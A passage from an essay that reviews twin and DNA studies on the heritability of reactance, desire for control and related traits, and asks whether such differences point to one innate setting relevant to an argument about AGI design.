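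The gap is more likely to come from the wording of the questions than from chance. With this many pairs, a rough 95% interval around .10 runs from zero to about .37, which barely overlaps with Littvay and colleagues' interval of .35 to .59. The two teams also studied largely the same people. The wording could matter because someone whose factory has just closed may report little control over her work and finances but still agree that she can do anything she sets her mind to. Twins who live in the same town could lose their jobs together, whether or not they are identical.

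Even the genetic part of the variation in perceived control may have little to do with beliefs themselves. Johnson and Krueger estimated that the genetic influences on perceived control correlated −.66 with those on the number of chronic illnesses. They suggested that healthy people have more energy to exert control, succeed more often and therefore feel more in control. If so, a gene that protects against arthritis could raise a person's perceived-control score.

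Other American data broadly support the view that such beliefs are heritable. In 837 pairs from a later round of the survey, Archontaki, Lewis and Bates found substantial genetic influence on environmental mastery, the sense that one can manage one's surroundings. Littvay and colleagues analysed answers from 356 identical and 240 fraternal pairs in Minnesota to two questions about politics, one of them about whether people like them had any say in what the government does. The combined answers had a heritability of .38.

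Littvay and colleagues report heritabilities of .34 and .37 for the two political questions taken separately, but identical twins correlated only about .20 on each question. Heritability can't exceed the identical-twin correlation, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

### Estimates at different ages

The childhood home may matter less as people grow older and choose their own surroundings, and the evidence from young people fits this. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports on self-directedness, a dimension of character that includes taking responsibility for one's own choices. Identical twins correlated .52 and fraternal twins .36. Genes accounted for an estimated 29% of the variation and shared environment for 22%, though the interval for genes ran from 9% to 50%.

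Johansson, Grant and colleagues (2001), in *Health locus of control in late life*, studied 141 pairs of twins aged 80 and over (71 identical, 70 fraternal). They asked whether the twins thought their health depended on their own behaviour, on chance, or on powerful others such as doctors. Beliefs about chance showed a significant effect of shared environment, as beliefs about luck did in the project with separated twins. Beliefs about powerful others ran in families, but the data couldn't show whether genes or upbringing was responsible. There was no evidence that twins were alike in how much influence they believed they had over their own health.

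The sample was too small for that last result to be strong evidence against genetic influence. With 71 identical pairs, a correlation must reach about .23 to differ reliably from zero, so genetic influence on a belief with a heritability of .20 would usually go undetected.

| Study | Sample | Belief | Genetic share | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* | children and adolescents | self-directedness | .29 | .22 |
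| Littvay and colleagues | US adults, about 25–75 | sense of control | .47 | .00 |
| Johnson and Krueger | US adults, 25–74 | control over areas of life | about .10 | about .23 |
| Mosing and colleagues | Swedes, 51–66 | locus of control | .30 | left out of the model |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Swedes, mostly over 50 | three locus subscales | .00 to .35 | .00 to .31 |
| Johansson and colleagues | twins aged 80 and over | health locus of control | none clearly shown | significant for chance only |

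The estimates in the table show no clear trend with age. The largest difference is between two studies of the same American adults, so the choice of questionnaire can easily outweigh any effect of age.

Comparisons within one study are fairer because everyone answers the same questions. Pedersen and colleagues compared the heritability of all their personality scales across four age bands, from under 50 to over 70, and found differences on only two scales. One was life direction, which was less heritable in the oldest band. By that age, illness, widowhood and the loss of a driving licence may have affected twins differently, so that genes explained less of the variation. But with so many scales tested, one or two differences could easily arise by chance, and the lower heritability could also reflect the oldest twins' generation rather than their age.

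Nowicki, Iles-Caven and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of, and Associations Between, Parent and Child Locus of Control Expectancies*, measured locus of control in British parents before their child's birth and again 6 and 18 years later, and in the child at ages 8 and 16. This design is good for tracing how stable locus of control is, but it can't separate genes from upbringing because the parents provided both.

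In 1982, Miller and Rose tried to separate additive genetic effects from dominance effects on Rotter's scale by studying twins together with other family members. Relatives differ in how many genes they share and in whether they grew up together. Parents and children share half of the additive effects but none of the dominance effects, so comparing them with twins can help to distinguish the two. Mosing and colleagues report that this study also gave a heritability of about .30, but they describe the study as "very small", so it adds little weight to their own estimate.

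### Evidence from measured genes

All these studies estimate genetic influence from how similar relatives are. In a genome-wide association study, researchers instead measure a very large number of genetic variants in each person's DNA and test, one variant at a time, whether people who carry it score higher or lower on a trait. Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five* describes such a study for the five broad personality traits. No such study seems to exist for locus of control, mastery or perceived control.

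A genome-wide study would avoid the equal-environments assumption because it wouldn't need to compare identical and fraternal twins. But it would need a very large sample, since almost all variants linked to personality have tiny effects, and the largest genetic samples rarely include a locus of control questionnaire. Testing variants one at a time also misses effects that depend on combinations. If Mosing and colleagues' data do reflect non-additive effects, a genome-wide study would account for well under 30% of the variation, however many people took part.

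### From belief in control to desire for control

Researchers who measure two traits in the same twins can calculate a genetic correlation, which is 0 if different genetic influences affect the two traits and 1 if the same ones do.

Mosing and colleagues calculated genetic correlations between locus of control and two other traits, inhibition and flow proneness. People with an internal locus of control were less inhibited, with an ordinary correlation of .23 and a genetic correlation of .42. For flow proneness, the ordinary correlation was .18 and the genetic correlation was .33. But about 78% of the genetic variation in locus of control was unrelated to either trait.

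Genes account for about two thirds of the observed correlation between locus of control and inhibition. Multiplying the square roots of the two heritabilities (.30 and .45) by the genetic correlation gives a genetic contribution of about .15, out of an observed .23. Mosing and colleagues describe almost the whole relationship as genetic, which seems too strong for these figures.

The same calculation gives a rough minimum for the heritability of desire for control, based on its correlation with locus of control. The two traits correlated .19 in the original validation of the Desirability of Control Scale. If two thirds of this correlation is also genetic, desire for control must be at least 5% heritable, since a genetic correlation can't exceed 1. The correlation of .46 that Burger found in another sample raises the minimum to 31%. With the first figure, desire for control might be hardly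 heritable, while with the second it would be at least as heritable as locus of control was in Mosing and colleagues' estimate. Both figures depend on the guess of two thirds, and if experience alone links the two traits, the minimum is zero.

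## Genetic evidence on defiance, obedience and independence

Nobody seems to have published a twin or adoption study that used a trait reactance questionnaire or the Desirability of Control Scale. Psychologists studying the Hong scale have mostly examined what it measures, as in *The factorial structure of the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale*, rather than whether its scores run in families. The premise that differences in reactance are partly genetic therefore lacks a direct test.

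Twin researchers have studied several traits that each resemble part of reactance or desire for control, including dominance, anger, respect for authority and independence. The value of these stand-ins depends on how closely their questions match those used to measure reactance or desire for control. The web note *measuring psychological reactance* (2026) lists Hong items such as "I consider advice from others to be an intrusion" and "The thought of being dependent on others aggravates me". Both concern the respondent's reaction to other people, which few of the stand-in measures cover.

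### Dominance, anger and restraint in the Minnesota twins

Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues (1988), in *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together*, gave the same personality questionnaire to four groups of adult twins: 217 identical and 114 fraternal pairs raised together, and 44 identical and 27 fraternal pairs raised apart. Half of the pairs raised apart were separated by about ten weeks of age, and the typical pair then spent almost 34 years without contact. Having all four groups allowed the researchers to estimate the effects of shared upbringing separately from non-additive genetic effects.

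The heritabilities of the questionnaire's 11 specific scales and three broad ones ranged from .39 to .58 and averaged .48. None of the scales measures reactance. The one called "control" measures planning and self-restraint, so its heritability of .44 is not an estimate for the desire to control one's life.

The broad scale called constraint may come closest to reactance. High scorers describe themselves as restrained, cautious, deferential and conventional. Low scorers are impulsive and fearless, and reject conventional limits on their behavior. They seem similar to the adventurous pupils in Moreira and colleagues' Portuguese study, who were the most reactant. Constraint had the highest heritability of all the scales (.58), and identical twins were almost as similar in it when raised apart (.57) as when raised together (.58). But someone can score low on constraint because they are impulsive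 and fearless, and still not mind being told what to do.

Social potency, the tendency to be forceful and enjoy influencing others, had a heritability of .54. It resembles the leadership items on the Desirability of Control Scale, but those items make up only part of the scale, and McCutcheon found no reliable link between desire for control and leadership. Social potency is also little help in understanding people who just want to be left alone.

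Identical twins raised together correlated .65 on social potency, while fraternal twins raised together correlated only .08. Falconer's formula would give a heritability of 1.14, which is more than the maximum possible value of 1. Tellegen and his co-workers attributed the pattern to non-additive genetic effects.

Family roles might also explain it. Tellegen and colleagues explain why families don't make their members equally dominant with a theory that dominant behaviour tends to draw submissive behaviour from others. If one fraternal twin always chooses the game, the other may get used to following. Growing up together would then make fraternal twins less alike, and those who grew up apart did correlate more highly, at .27. With only 27 pairs, though, the 95% interval runs from roughly −.1 to .6. Identical twins also show no sign of being pushed into different roles, since those who grew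 up together were slightly more alike in social potency than those who grew up apart.

Two of the other scales correspond to separate steps in Brehm's theory. The alienation scale measures the feeling that other people mistreat and exploit you. Someone who feels this way might take a request as an attempt to push him around, and so perceive more threats to his freedom. The scale's heritability was .45, but the standard error was .13, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .2 to .7. The aggression scale, with a heritability of .44, measures readiness to fight and take revenge, which overlaps with the anger in reactance. Neither scale has items about freedom. Liu and Wang found that people who placed a high value on freedom were hardly any angrier than others, so the genes behind aggression may have little to do with how much people value freedom.

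### Believing that people should obey

In the 1988 results of the Minnesota study of separated twins, alienation and traditionalism, the scale nearest to obedience, each had a heritability of .45. A textbook summary that psychology students may have read, 1cademy's *Heritable Personality Traits Identified in Twin Studies*, lists alienation and "obedience to authority" among the traits for which the study found heritabilities above .50. The label "obedience to authority" is a bigger problem than the number, because the traditionalism scale doesn't measure whether people obey.

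Traditionalism is a set of opinions about how everyone should live. The definition quoted in MindBlog's *How much do our genes influence our political beliefs* (2014) includes strict moral standards, strict child-rearing, respect for religious institutions and opposition to rebelliousness. A man can hold all these opinions and still get angry when the council tells him which day to put his bins out. He may believe that young people should defer to their elders, for example, and see no reason to defer to council officials younger than he is.

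The heritability estimate for traditionalism depends heavily on whether the twins grew up together or apart. Among twins raised together, identical pairs correlated .50 and fraternal pairs .47, so Falconer's formula gives a heritability of .06. Among twins raised apart, identical pairs correlated .53, which by itself implies a heritability of .53. The .45 estimate comes from fitting one model to all four groups of twins.

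Tellegen and colleagues suggest that twins who grow up together influence each other's values, and that this matters most for fraternal twins because they have more differences to reduce. Another explanation is that people tend to marry someone who shares their politics and religion, so a traditional mother and a traditional father may both carry gene variants that incline people to be traditional. Their fraternal twins will then share more than half of the relevant variants, which raises the fraternal correlation and makes Falconer's formula underestimate heritability. This would also raise the correlation for separated fraternal twins, which was fairly high (.39).

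Ludeke and Krueger (2013), in *Authoritarianism as a personality trait*, took such marriages into account. They studied right-wing authoritarianism, which combines conventional values, submission to established authorities and hostility towards people who break the rules. One item is the claim that the country will be great if, among other things, we "do what the authorities tell us to do". Twins from Minnesota answered a 30-item version in the early 1990s and a 15-item version in 2008 or 2009, and 540 completed both.

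In the first round, scores correlated .67 between identical twins and .49 between fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of .36 by Falconer's formula. Ludeke and Krueger assumed that spouses' scores correlate .40, in which case fraternal twins would share about 59% of the relevant genetic variation instead of 50%, and their estimate rose to .46. The heritability estimate from the second round was .41. Shared environment accounted for about a fifth of the variation in both rounds, more than for any of the Minnesota scales discussed so far.

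Authoritarianism was also very stable. Scores from the two rounds, about 15 years apart, correlated .74, and genetic influences accounted for an estimated 58% of that stability. The genetic influences in the two rounds were almost perfectly correlated, so changes in scores came mostly from events in individual lives. A similar design could show how stable reactance is.

Respect for authority seems to be part of a wider outlook. In *Obedience to traditional authority*, Ludeke, Johnson and Bouchard (2013) measured authoritarianism, conservatism and religious fundamentalism in twins raised apart. A single heritable factor best explained all three, and its genetic influences overlapped heavily with those on traditionalism. Because the twins grew up in different homes, the result can't be due to parents teaching both twins the same beliefs.

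Upbringing probably matters as well. *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a twin study in which the household substantially influenced people's desire for social conformity, while experiences outside the family had more influence on their preference for some groups to dominate others. The household's influence is consistent with the shared-environment effect that Ludeke and Krueger found.

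These studies give the best evidence that attitudes to obedience are partly genetic, but their findings are hard to apply to reactance. Earlier research had found the negative relation between reactance and authoritarianism that would be expected if the two were opposites, but McKay found no relation in his Californian students. Authoritarianism is about whom people in general ought to obey, and someone who thinks other people should do as they are told may strongly resist doing so himself.

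### Independence and self-direction

A questionnaire about thinking for oneself should be closer to reactance than one about the virtues of authority. In *Genetic Influences on Psychological Well-Being*, Archontaki, Lewis and Bates (2013) studied 837 American twin pairs, 240 of them identical, using a 42-item questionnaire that includes an autonomy scale. Agreeing with the item "I tend to be influenced by people with strong opinions" lowers the autonomy score.

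This is not quite the reverse of the Hong item "I resist the attempts of others to influence me", because people can remain uninfluenced without resisting. A woman who listens politely to her brother's opinions on schools, thanks him and sends her children wherever she had already decided would score high on autonomy without showing any reactance. Finnish parents' answers to the mistranslated item about being able to resist influence were almost unrelated to the rest of the Hong scale, so the autonomy scale may measure something reactant people have no more of than anyone else.

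Identical twins correlated .41 in autonomy and fraternal twins only .04. The published model implies a heritability of about .36. More than half of that genetic variation came from a factor that also affected environmental mastery very slightly, but none of the other four parts of well-being. Independence of judgement therefore seems to have largely separate genetic influences.

Archontaki and colleagues measured both autonomy and environmental mastery, which is close to perceived control, in the same people. The two traits correlated at .36, and their genetic correlation was .69. If autonomy can stand in for desire for control, this suggests that many of the genes that affect belief in control also affect the desire for it.

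Alternatively, the genes behind this correlation may influence how highly people rate themselves and have no particular connection to wanting control. About four fifths of the genetic correlation came from a general factor that affected every part of well-being, especially self-acceptance. People who are pleased with themselves will tend to say both that they run their lives well and that they think for themselves.

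Self-directedness is mostly about being responsible and purposeful, though it too sounds like independence. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* gives as an example item the statement that one's natural responses are based on good habits. A teenager who agrees probably does his homework, and his parents may never need to order him to. The heritability of self-directedness among these 15-year-olds is therefore better evidence about conscientious habits than about resistance to orders.

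The same twins completed a scale of novelty seeking, a trait on which the most reactant pupils in Moreira and colleagues' study scored very high. Novelty seeking had a heritability of .44 and no detectable effect of shared environment. It was negatively correlated with self-directedness, so a researcher who chose self-directedness as a stand-in for reactance because of its name could end up studying the least defiant teenagers in the sample.

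Shared environment may also affect self-directedness only while people live with their parents. The Swedish researchers cite a study of 296 Japanese twin pairs in which genes and individual experience were enough to explain self-directedness, and they report that studies of adults have generally found no effect of a shared home. This matters for reactance because much of the research uses students, many of whom have just left home. A twin study of first-year undergraduates might find some influence of upbringing that would disappear by the time they were thirty.

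Self-direction can also be a value. In Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, people who prize self-direction think it important to choose their own thoughts and actions. This value is closer to desire for control than responsible habits are, but Liu and Wang found that students who valued their freedom highly were barely more inclined than others to argue or resist influence. Even with a precise estimate of the value's heritability, we would not know how people behave when somebody takes their freedom away.

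### Comparing the stand-ins

All the studies in the table used self-ratings. The correlations for the Minnesota scales come from twins raised together, while the genetic and shared-environment estimates are also based on twins raised apart.

| Trait | Study | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genetic share | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Tellegen and colleagues | .58 | .25 | .58 | .00 |
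| Social potency | Tellegen and colleagues | .65 | .08 | .54 | .10 |
| Alienation | Tellegen and colleagues | .55 | .38 | .45 | .11 |
| Aggression | Tellegen and colleagues | .43 | .14 | .44 | .00 |
| Traditionalism | Tellegen and colleagues | .50 | .47 | .45 | .12 |
| Authoritarianism, first round | Ludeke and Krueger | .67 | .49 | .46 | .22 |
| Autonomy | Archontaki and colleagues | .41 | .04 | about .36 | left out of the model |
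| Novelty seeking | *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* | .45 | .14 | .44 | .00 |
| Self-directedness | *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* | .52 | .36 | .29 | .22 |

The genetic shares are similar across very different traits. Most are between .35 and .55, whether the questions are about picking fights or honouring one's forefathers. Researchers had noticed this similarity before 1988. Tellegen and colleagues cite a study in which altruism and aggression both had heritabilities of about .50, although one might expect parents and schools to try harder to shape these two traits than almost any others.

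The traits differ more in how alike fraternal twins are. Fraternal twins are less than half as alike as identical twins in social potency, autonomy, aggression and novelty seeking, but much more than half as alike in traditionalism and authoritarianism. Broadly, fraternal twins tend to agree about how much authority people should have, but are not much alike in how forceful or independent they are.

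Reactance could follow either pattern. If genes act in combination, as they may for social potency and autonomy, identical twins may be very similar in reactance while parents and children hardly resemble each other, because parents pass on single variants but rarely whole combinations. A stubborn couple could then have easy-going children, and the trait would still be heritable in the broad sense. But similar twin correlations might also arise if fraternal twins exaggerate their differences or identical twins influence each other more, and the correlations in the table can't separate these explanations.

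### Defiant children

Some symptoms of oppositional defiant disorder, a diagnosis for children who are unusually angry and uncooperative, look more like reactance than anything these adult scales measure. The symptoms are often divided into groups, and the headstrong group includes arguing with adults, ignoring rules and annoying people on purpose. Headstrong children seem to act on the thought in one of the Hong items, which says that when something is prohibited, the respondent usually thinks "That's exactly what I am going to do".

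However, parents usually provide the ratings in this research, and they observe a child's behavior, whereas adults rating themselves can also report their motives. A father knows that his daughter didn't put her shoes on, but not whether she objected to the order, was absorbed in a game or hadn't heard him. Only the objection is reactance. Genes that affect attention could therefore make a child look defiant by causing her to miss what her parents say.

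Adults filling in the Hong scale know what they think when someone gives them an order, but their answers may also reflect how they like to see themselves. Genes that affect self-image would then influence their scores, even if those genes had no effect on how often they refused to do as they were told at age six.

Having one parent rate both twins also distorts twin correlations. Suppose a parent's own standards account for 20% of the variation in scores, because some parents call any argument defiance and others put up with almost anything. Each parent applies the same standards to both twins, so the identical and fraternal correlations both rise by .20. Falconer's formula attributes all of this increase to shared environment, although it reflects the parents' judgement and not the children's behaviour.

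Parents' ratings can also bias estimates of heritability. If parents exaggerate the differences between fraternal twins, calling one "the difficult one" and the other "the easy one", the fraternal correlation falls and heritability looks higher than it is. If they confuse identical twins or lump them together, the identical correlation rises, which also inflates heritability. Studies of self-control find higher heritability from parents' ratings than from self-ratings. This could be bias, but parents may also see their children's self-control more clearly than the children do.

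Even accurate ratings might reflect different causes at different ages. Children can't choose their parents or school, so they have rules to fight about every day, while adults can choose a job with fewer orders or a partner who doesn't give them. A boy who fought his parents over every bedtime may become a freelance photographer who hasn't been told what to do in years and might have trouble saying how he would react if he were.

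To find out whether the same genes influence childhood defiance and adult reactance, researchers would have to follow twins from childhood into adulthood. They could, for example, collect parents' ratings of defiance at age six and give the same twins the Hong scale at thirty. If one twin's childhood defiance predicted the other's adult reactance more strongly in identical than in fraternal pairs, genes that affect both traits would be the likely reason. Without a study of this kind, researchers can't use the heritability of headstrong behaviour to estimate that of adult reactance, however high it is.

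### A guess at the heritability of reactance

A reasonable guess is that genetic differences account for between a quarter and a half of the variation in adults' reactance scores, with a heritability of about .40 most likely. The guess is based mainly on other personality questionnaires, almost all of which give a figure near this range if they are reliable. The Hong scale probably does too, since it is also a self-report questionnaire and its high and low scorers differ in ordinary personality traits.

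Those personality traits allow a rough check on the heritability of reactance. In McKay's data, they and two political attitudes together accounted for about 34% of the differences in reactance. If that part is half genetic, it contributes .17 to the heritability. The total is then .17 if the rest of reactance is not genetic at all, and .50 if the rest is also half genetic. This calculation assumes that the genetic influences on the two parts are independent. Both figures would be somewhat lower for raw questionnaire scores, because McKay's model had removed much of the random error from the scores used here.

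The guess also assumes that twin studies get heritability roughly right. Tellegen and colleagues defend this assumption partly by citing Loehlin and Nichols, who found in 1976 that identical twins whose parents had treated them more alike were hardly more similar in personality. Further support comes from identical twins raised apart, who were nearly as similar as those raised together, with median correlations of .49 and .52 across the 11 specific scales.

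Non-twin relatives are much less alike than these figures suggest. PsyPost's *Life satisfaction and personality share strong genetic roots* reports that the personalities of siblings, and of parents and their children, are typically only around 15% similar. If that means a correlation of .15, and relatives are alike only because of additive genetic effects, heritability would be about .30. Twin studies may therefore overestimate heritability. Alternatively, their estimates may be right, but much of the heritability may come from combinations of genes that siblings rarely share.

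Self-ratings could also hide some of the family resemblance. Two equally stubborn brothers might score differently because only one of them has noticed that he is stubborn. René Mõttus and colleagues tried to address this in data on over 32,000 Estonians by combining people's own ratings with those of someone who knew them well. Ratings by acquaintances would also be useful in studies of reactance.

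None of this evidence can replace a direct measurement of the heritability of reactance. The stand-in measures were all chosen because their items look similar to those on reactance scales, but the similarity is often superficial. Two questionnaires about perceived control gave very different heritabilities in largely the same American twins, so the heritability of reactance scores could easily fall outside the range from .25 to .50. If the Hong scale combines a quick temper with a love of freedom, its total score could also be heritable because temper is, even if love of freedom comes mostly from experience.

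The same range is the best available guess for desire for control, though there is even less evidence for it. Social potency resembles the part about leading others, and autonomy resembles the part about making one's own decisions, but none of the stand-in traits closely matches the items about preparing for problems. Twin researchers have found at least some genetic influence on nearly every aspect of personality they have measured, so reactance and desire for control are both very likely heritable to some degree, which is all the premise in the argument about AGI requires.

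A direct study would be cheap. The Hong scale has 14 items, about as many as the locus of control questionnaire that Mosing and colleagues included in their survey of Swedish twins. If the true heritability is .40, about 1,100 identical and 1,100 fraternal pairs would be enough to estimate it to within .15 using Falconer's formula. The Swedish survey had 3,375 pairs in all. The hardest part might be getting highly reactant twins to answer. If identical twins tend to refuse together, the pairs most alike in reactance would be missing from the results.

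## Whether heritable differences point to one innate setting

Reactance is probably heritable, so genes have some influence on how strongly people resent being given orders. Under the third premise of the argument about AGI, genes do this by changing an innate parameter, such as how bad it feels to lose a freedom. Twin studies can't show this, because they measure how alike relatives are, and that likeness could arise in many ways.

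### Innate traits and heritable traits

Steven Byrnes contrasts arms with divorce in his 2025 essay *Heritability*. Having two arms is innate but barely heritable. Divorce is heritable, but nobody is born with an instinct for it, and it couldn't exist in a society without marriage. Genes affect it indirectly, through personality, looks and much else. One man gets divorced because he keeps having affairs, and another because his depression wears his wife down. Genes may have raised both men's risk, but probably not the same genes.

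The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer calls this "outcome heritability". He explains in his book and in an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, that people with similar genes tend to take similar paths through life and end up in similar places, even though no genetic system represents those places. He contrasts this with "essence heritability", where a recognizable genetic system corresponds to the trait. His clearest example is Huntington's disease, a brain disorder caused by a fault in a single gene.

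A dislike of being controlled could be innate and much the same in everyone, as having arms is, while people differ in reactance for other reasons. Reactance could also result from many different tendencies, as divorce does. The argument about AGI holds only if reactance is more like eye colour, which varies mainly because people's genes give them different amounts of one pigment.

### Routes from genes to a reactance score

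Suppose five employees get the email about the new report template. All five score 55 on the Hong scale, well above average, and genes contributed to each score.

Anna finds losing a choice unpleasant in itself, however politely her manager puts it. In reward-function terms, a loss of freedom has a large negative weight for her. Ben minds orders no more than most people do, but he tends to hear suggestions as orders, even a friendly one about the template. Chloe has a quick temper and gets just as angry about things that don't limit her freedom, such as a faulty printer.

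Dev was a clever talker as a child and won most arguments with his parents, so he learned that resisting pays. Ella looks much younger than she is. People have bossed her about all her life, and she is sick of it.

Both ordinary twin studies and studies of twins raised apart would count all five routes as genetic. Ella's identical twin would have the same young face and probably get the same treatment, even in another family. Turkheimer borrows a more extreme example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that starves, bullies and neglects red-haired children. In that society, genes for red hair would look like genes for low IQ.

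Byrnes points out that the twin method correctly counts genetic effects that work through a child's environment. If a strong-willed child provokes his parents into being stricter, and the strictness then changes him, the change belongs in the heritability estimate because his genes started it. Parents will then treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which is consistent with the equal-environments assumption. The assumption fails only if parents treat identical twins more alike because they know the twins are identical.

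Only Anna has the setting that the argument about AGI describes. Dev and Ella have no setting for reactance. Ben's threshold for noticing threats and Chloe's temper could also be innate parameters if they are fixed before learning, but lowering them would have other effects. For example, a calmer Chloe might stop shouting at the printer but quietly keep using the old template.

Existing data don't show how common each route is. Liu and Wang's results suggest that anger matters, and McKay's suggest that entitlement does too. To separate the routes, researchers could ask twins how much pressure they see in a set of ambiguous messages, how angry they get at things unrelated to freedom, and how much they mind losing a choice. Researchers could then calculate how much the genetic influences on each measure overlap with those on reactance. If nearly all the overlap were with the last measure, Anna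 would be the typical case.

### How far genes move the trait

Even if everyone were like Anna, there might be nobody without the drive. Researchers can use the heritability estimate to calculate roughly how far genes shift people from the average.

Mosing and colleagues estimated that genes account for .30 of the variance in locus of control. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the genetic standard deviation would be √.30, or about .55, of the trait's standard deviation. If a woman's genes put her two genetic standard deviations below average, lower than about 98% of people, her expected score would be 2 × .55, or about 1.1, trait standard deviations below average, which is lower than about 86% of people.

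Her actual score also depends on her experiences and on measurement error, which together have a standard deviation of √.70, or about .84. If everything follows a bell curve, about one in ten people with her genetic disposition will still score above average.

| Heritability | Genetic standard deviation | Expected score, two genetic standard deviations below average | Chance of scoring above average anyway |
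|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .55 | −1.10 | about 10% |
| .40 | .63 | −1.26 | about 5% |
| .50 | .71 | −1.41 | about 2% |

Suppose the average Hong score is 42, the midpoint of the scale, and the standard deviation is 8. With a heritability of .30, the woman's expected score is about 33, or an average answer of 2.4 out of 5 per item. The one person in a million with the lowest genetic disposition would have an expected score of about 21, still above the minimum of 14.

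The last figure assumes that genetic effects add up in the same way at the extremes. Byrnes warns against this assumption when discussing people who want to use genetics to push a trait to the edge of the human range or beyond. A relationship can be nearly linear for most people but not at the extremes.

People with low scores therefore probably have a weaker drive, or fewer occasions for it, rather than no drive at all. The questionnaire can't show whether anyone lacks the drive completely, because its minimum score doesn't correspond to having none. Someone could score 14 because she wants to decide very little for herself, and still fight hard over the one thing she cares about.

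A few people are born unable to feel pain, often because of rare mutations in a single gene, and they are plainly different from people who merely tolerate pain well. Nobody seems to have described people born without reactance. If such people existed, they would be much better evidence for an innate setting than any number of people with fairly low reactance scores.

### What DNA studies have found

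Researchers once hoped to find individual genes with a noticeable effect on personality. In the 1990s and early 2000s, they tested a small number of likely candidates, such as a gene that regulates the availability of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) report in *Personality Genomics* that almost none of these findings held up in later studies. Early genome-wide association studies also had little success. One from 2010, with 4,000 Italians, found no reliable variants for any of the Big Five traits.

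*A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* (2024) used data on up to 682,688 people. It linked 208 regions of the genome to neuroticism, but only 14 to extraversion, 7 to openness, 3 to agreeableness and 2 to conscientiousness.

The researchers then calculated polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many variants in one person's DNA, and tested them on 4,532 other people. The scores explained between 1% and 3% of the differences in each trait. The score for agreeableness explained the most, 3%, which is a correlation of about .17 with the trait. In the earlier research that Moreira and colleagues cite, agreeableness correlated −.47 with reactance. If the polygenic score for agreeableness predicted reactance only through agreeableness, its correlation with reactance would be about −.08, too weak to be useful for identifying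 people low in reactance.

*Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) is larger still, with 46 cohorts and between 611,037 and 1.14 million people. According to Nature Asia (2026), it found 1,260 variants linked to personality, 824 of them new. Common variants of the kind it measured accounted for an estimated 7.4% to 10.6% of the variation in each trait.

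Personality is extremely polygenic. Schwaba and colleagues think many thousands of variants may matter, and some researchers expect nearly every variant in the genome to have some link with personality. There could still be a single setting, since height is a single quantity and thousands of variants affect it too. But with so many variants involved, nobody can expect to find "the reactance gene" and use it to identify which part of the brain to change.

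These studies also make it less likely that a variant is linked to a trait merely because it is more common in certain families, such as poor ones, whose circumstances affect the trait. Comparing siblings largely removes this problem. Adjusting for the parents' DNA reduces the share of the variation in years of education that a polygenic score explains from 13% to 3%. For personality, Schwaba and colleagues report that family circumstances hardly distort the results. Comparing siblings doesn't rule out Ella's route, though, because siblings can differ genetically in how young they look.

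### The gap between twins and DNA

Common variants explain about 10% of the differences between people in a typical personality trait, while twin and family studies put the heritability at 30% to 60%. Geneticists call this gap "missing heritability".

Heritability estimates from studies of relatives also disagree. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* describes a 2015 meta-analysis by Vukasović and Bratko, who combined results from more than 100,000 people and estimated overall heritability at about .40. The average was .47 in twin studies but .22 in family and adoption studies.

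Part of the gap exists because genome-wide studies mostly measure common variants, so they miss rare ones and larger changes to the structure of DNA. Byrnes thinks this explains most of the missing heritability for height and blood pressure. For personality, he thinks most of it comes from non-additive genetic effects, which depend on combinations of variants.

Byrnes's explanation would account for both differences, because genome-wide studies miss such effects and only identical twins fully share them. He cites a study of neuroticism in which the correlation was .42 to .49 between identical twins, but only .07 to .14 between siblings and .12 to .19 between parents and children.

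The best evidence for his view comes from Keller, Coventry and colleagues (2005), in *Widespread Evidence for Non-Additive Genetic Variation in Cloninger’s and Eysenck’s Personality Dimensions*. They studied 9,672 Australian twins and 3,241 of their siblings. Adding siblings makes non-additive effects much easier to detect, because two twins and two siblings provide six comparisons between relatives instead of the one that a pair of twins provides.

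Total heritability was two to three times the additive part for six of the eight traits measured, including novelty seeking and harm avoidance, on which the most reactant Portuguese pupils stood out. If such a trait's heritability is estimated at .45 from identical twins, the additive part would be only about .15 to .23. That is fairly close to the 10% estimated from DNA, and rare variants could plausibly account for the difference.

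Fraternal twins were no more alike on these six traits than ordinary siblings, so being the same age made no obvious difference. The comparison can't rule out that identical twins influence each other in some special way, which would produce the same pattern. Keller and colleagues consider this explanation untenable because studies of separated twins have found similar results. But Pedersen and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their separated twins, so the objection remains open.

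Other geneticists have searched for interactions between genes and found little. Byrnes replies that they mostly studied traits such as height, and that the interactions would be too small to find one by one. Suppose serious sports injuries depend on thrill-seeking multiplied by weak bones, and 1,000 genetic variants affect each. There would be a million pairs of interacting variants, each with a tiny effect. This is a good reason not to treat the failed searches as strong evidence against him, but it also makes his explanation hard to test directly.

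Turkheimer agrees that identical twins are more alike than the resemblance between other relatives would predict. He told Aftab that attributing this to interactions between genes is speculative, because the data show only that behavioural similarity does not increase in a straight line with genetic similarity. He also calls it an illusion that the statistical components of variance correspond to separate causes. He accepts that some conditions, somewhere between Huntington's disease and divorce, may turn out to have clusters of identifiable mechanisms, but says that this idea has worked better in theory than in practice.

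Byrnes is more hopeful about finding mechanisms. In his model, genes have roughly additive effects on underlying traits, which combine in complicated ways to produce outcomes such as neuroticism or divorce. Some of the underlying traits could well be innate settings. But a reactance score looks more like one of the outcomes, and how the settings combine would matter a great deal to anyone trying to reduce reactance.

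If reactance requires both a quick temper and a strong wish to choose for oneself, as an injury in Byrnes's example requires both recklessness and weak bones, then removing either trait would remove the reactance. If either trait is enough by itself, a designer would have to remove both. Byrnes thinks that many outcomes work the second way. He suspects, for instance, that doctors diagnose antisocial personality disorder in two rather different groups, one with a problem controlling anger and one that is hard to arouse. Liu and Wang found almost no correlation between valuing freedom and being prone to anger, so it is at least plausible that reactance has two separate ingredients.

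### From heritable values to innate ones

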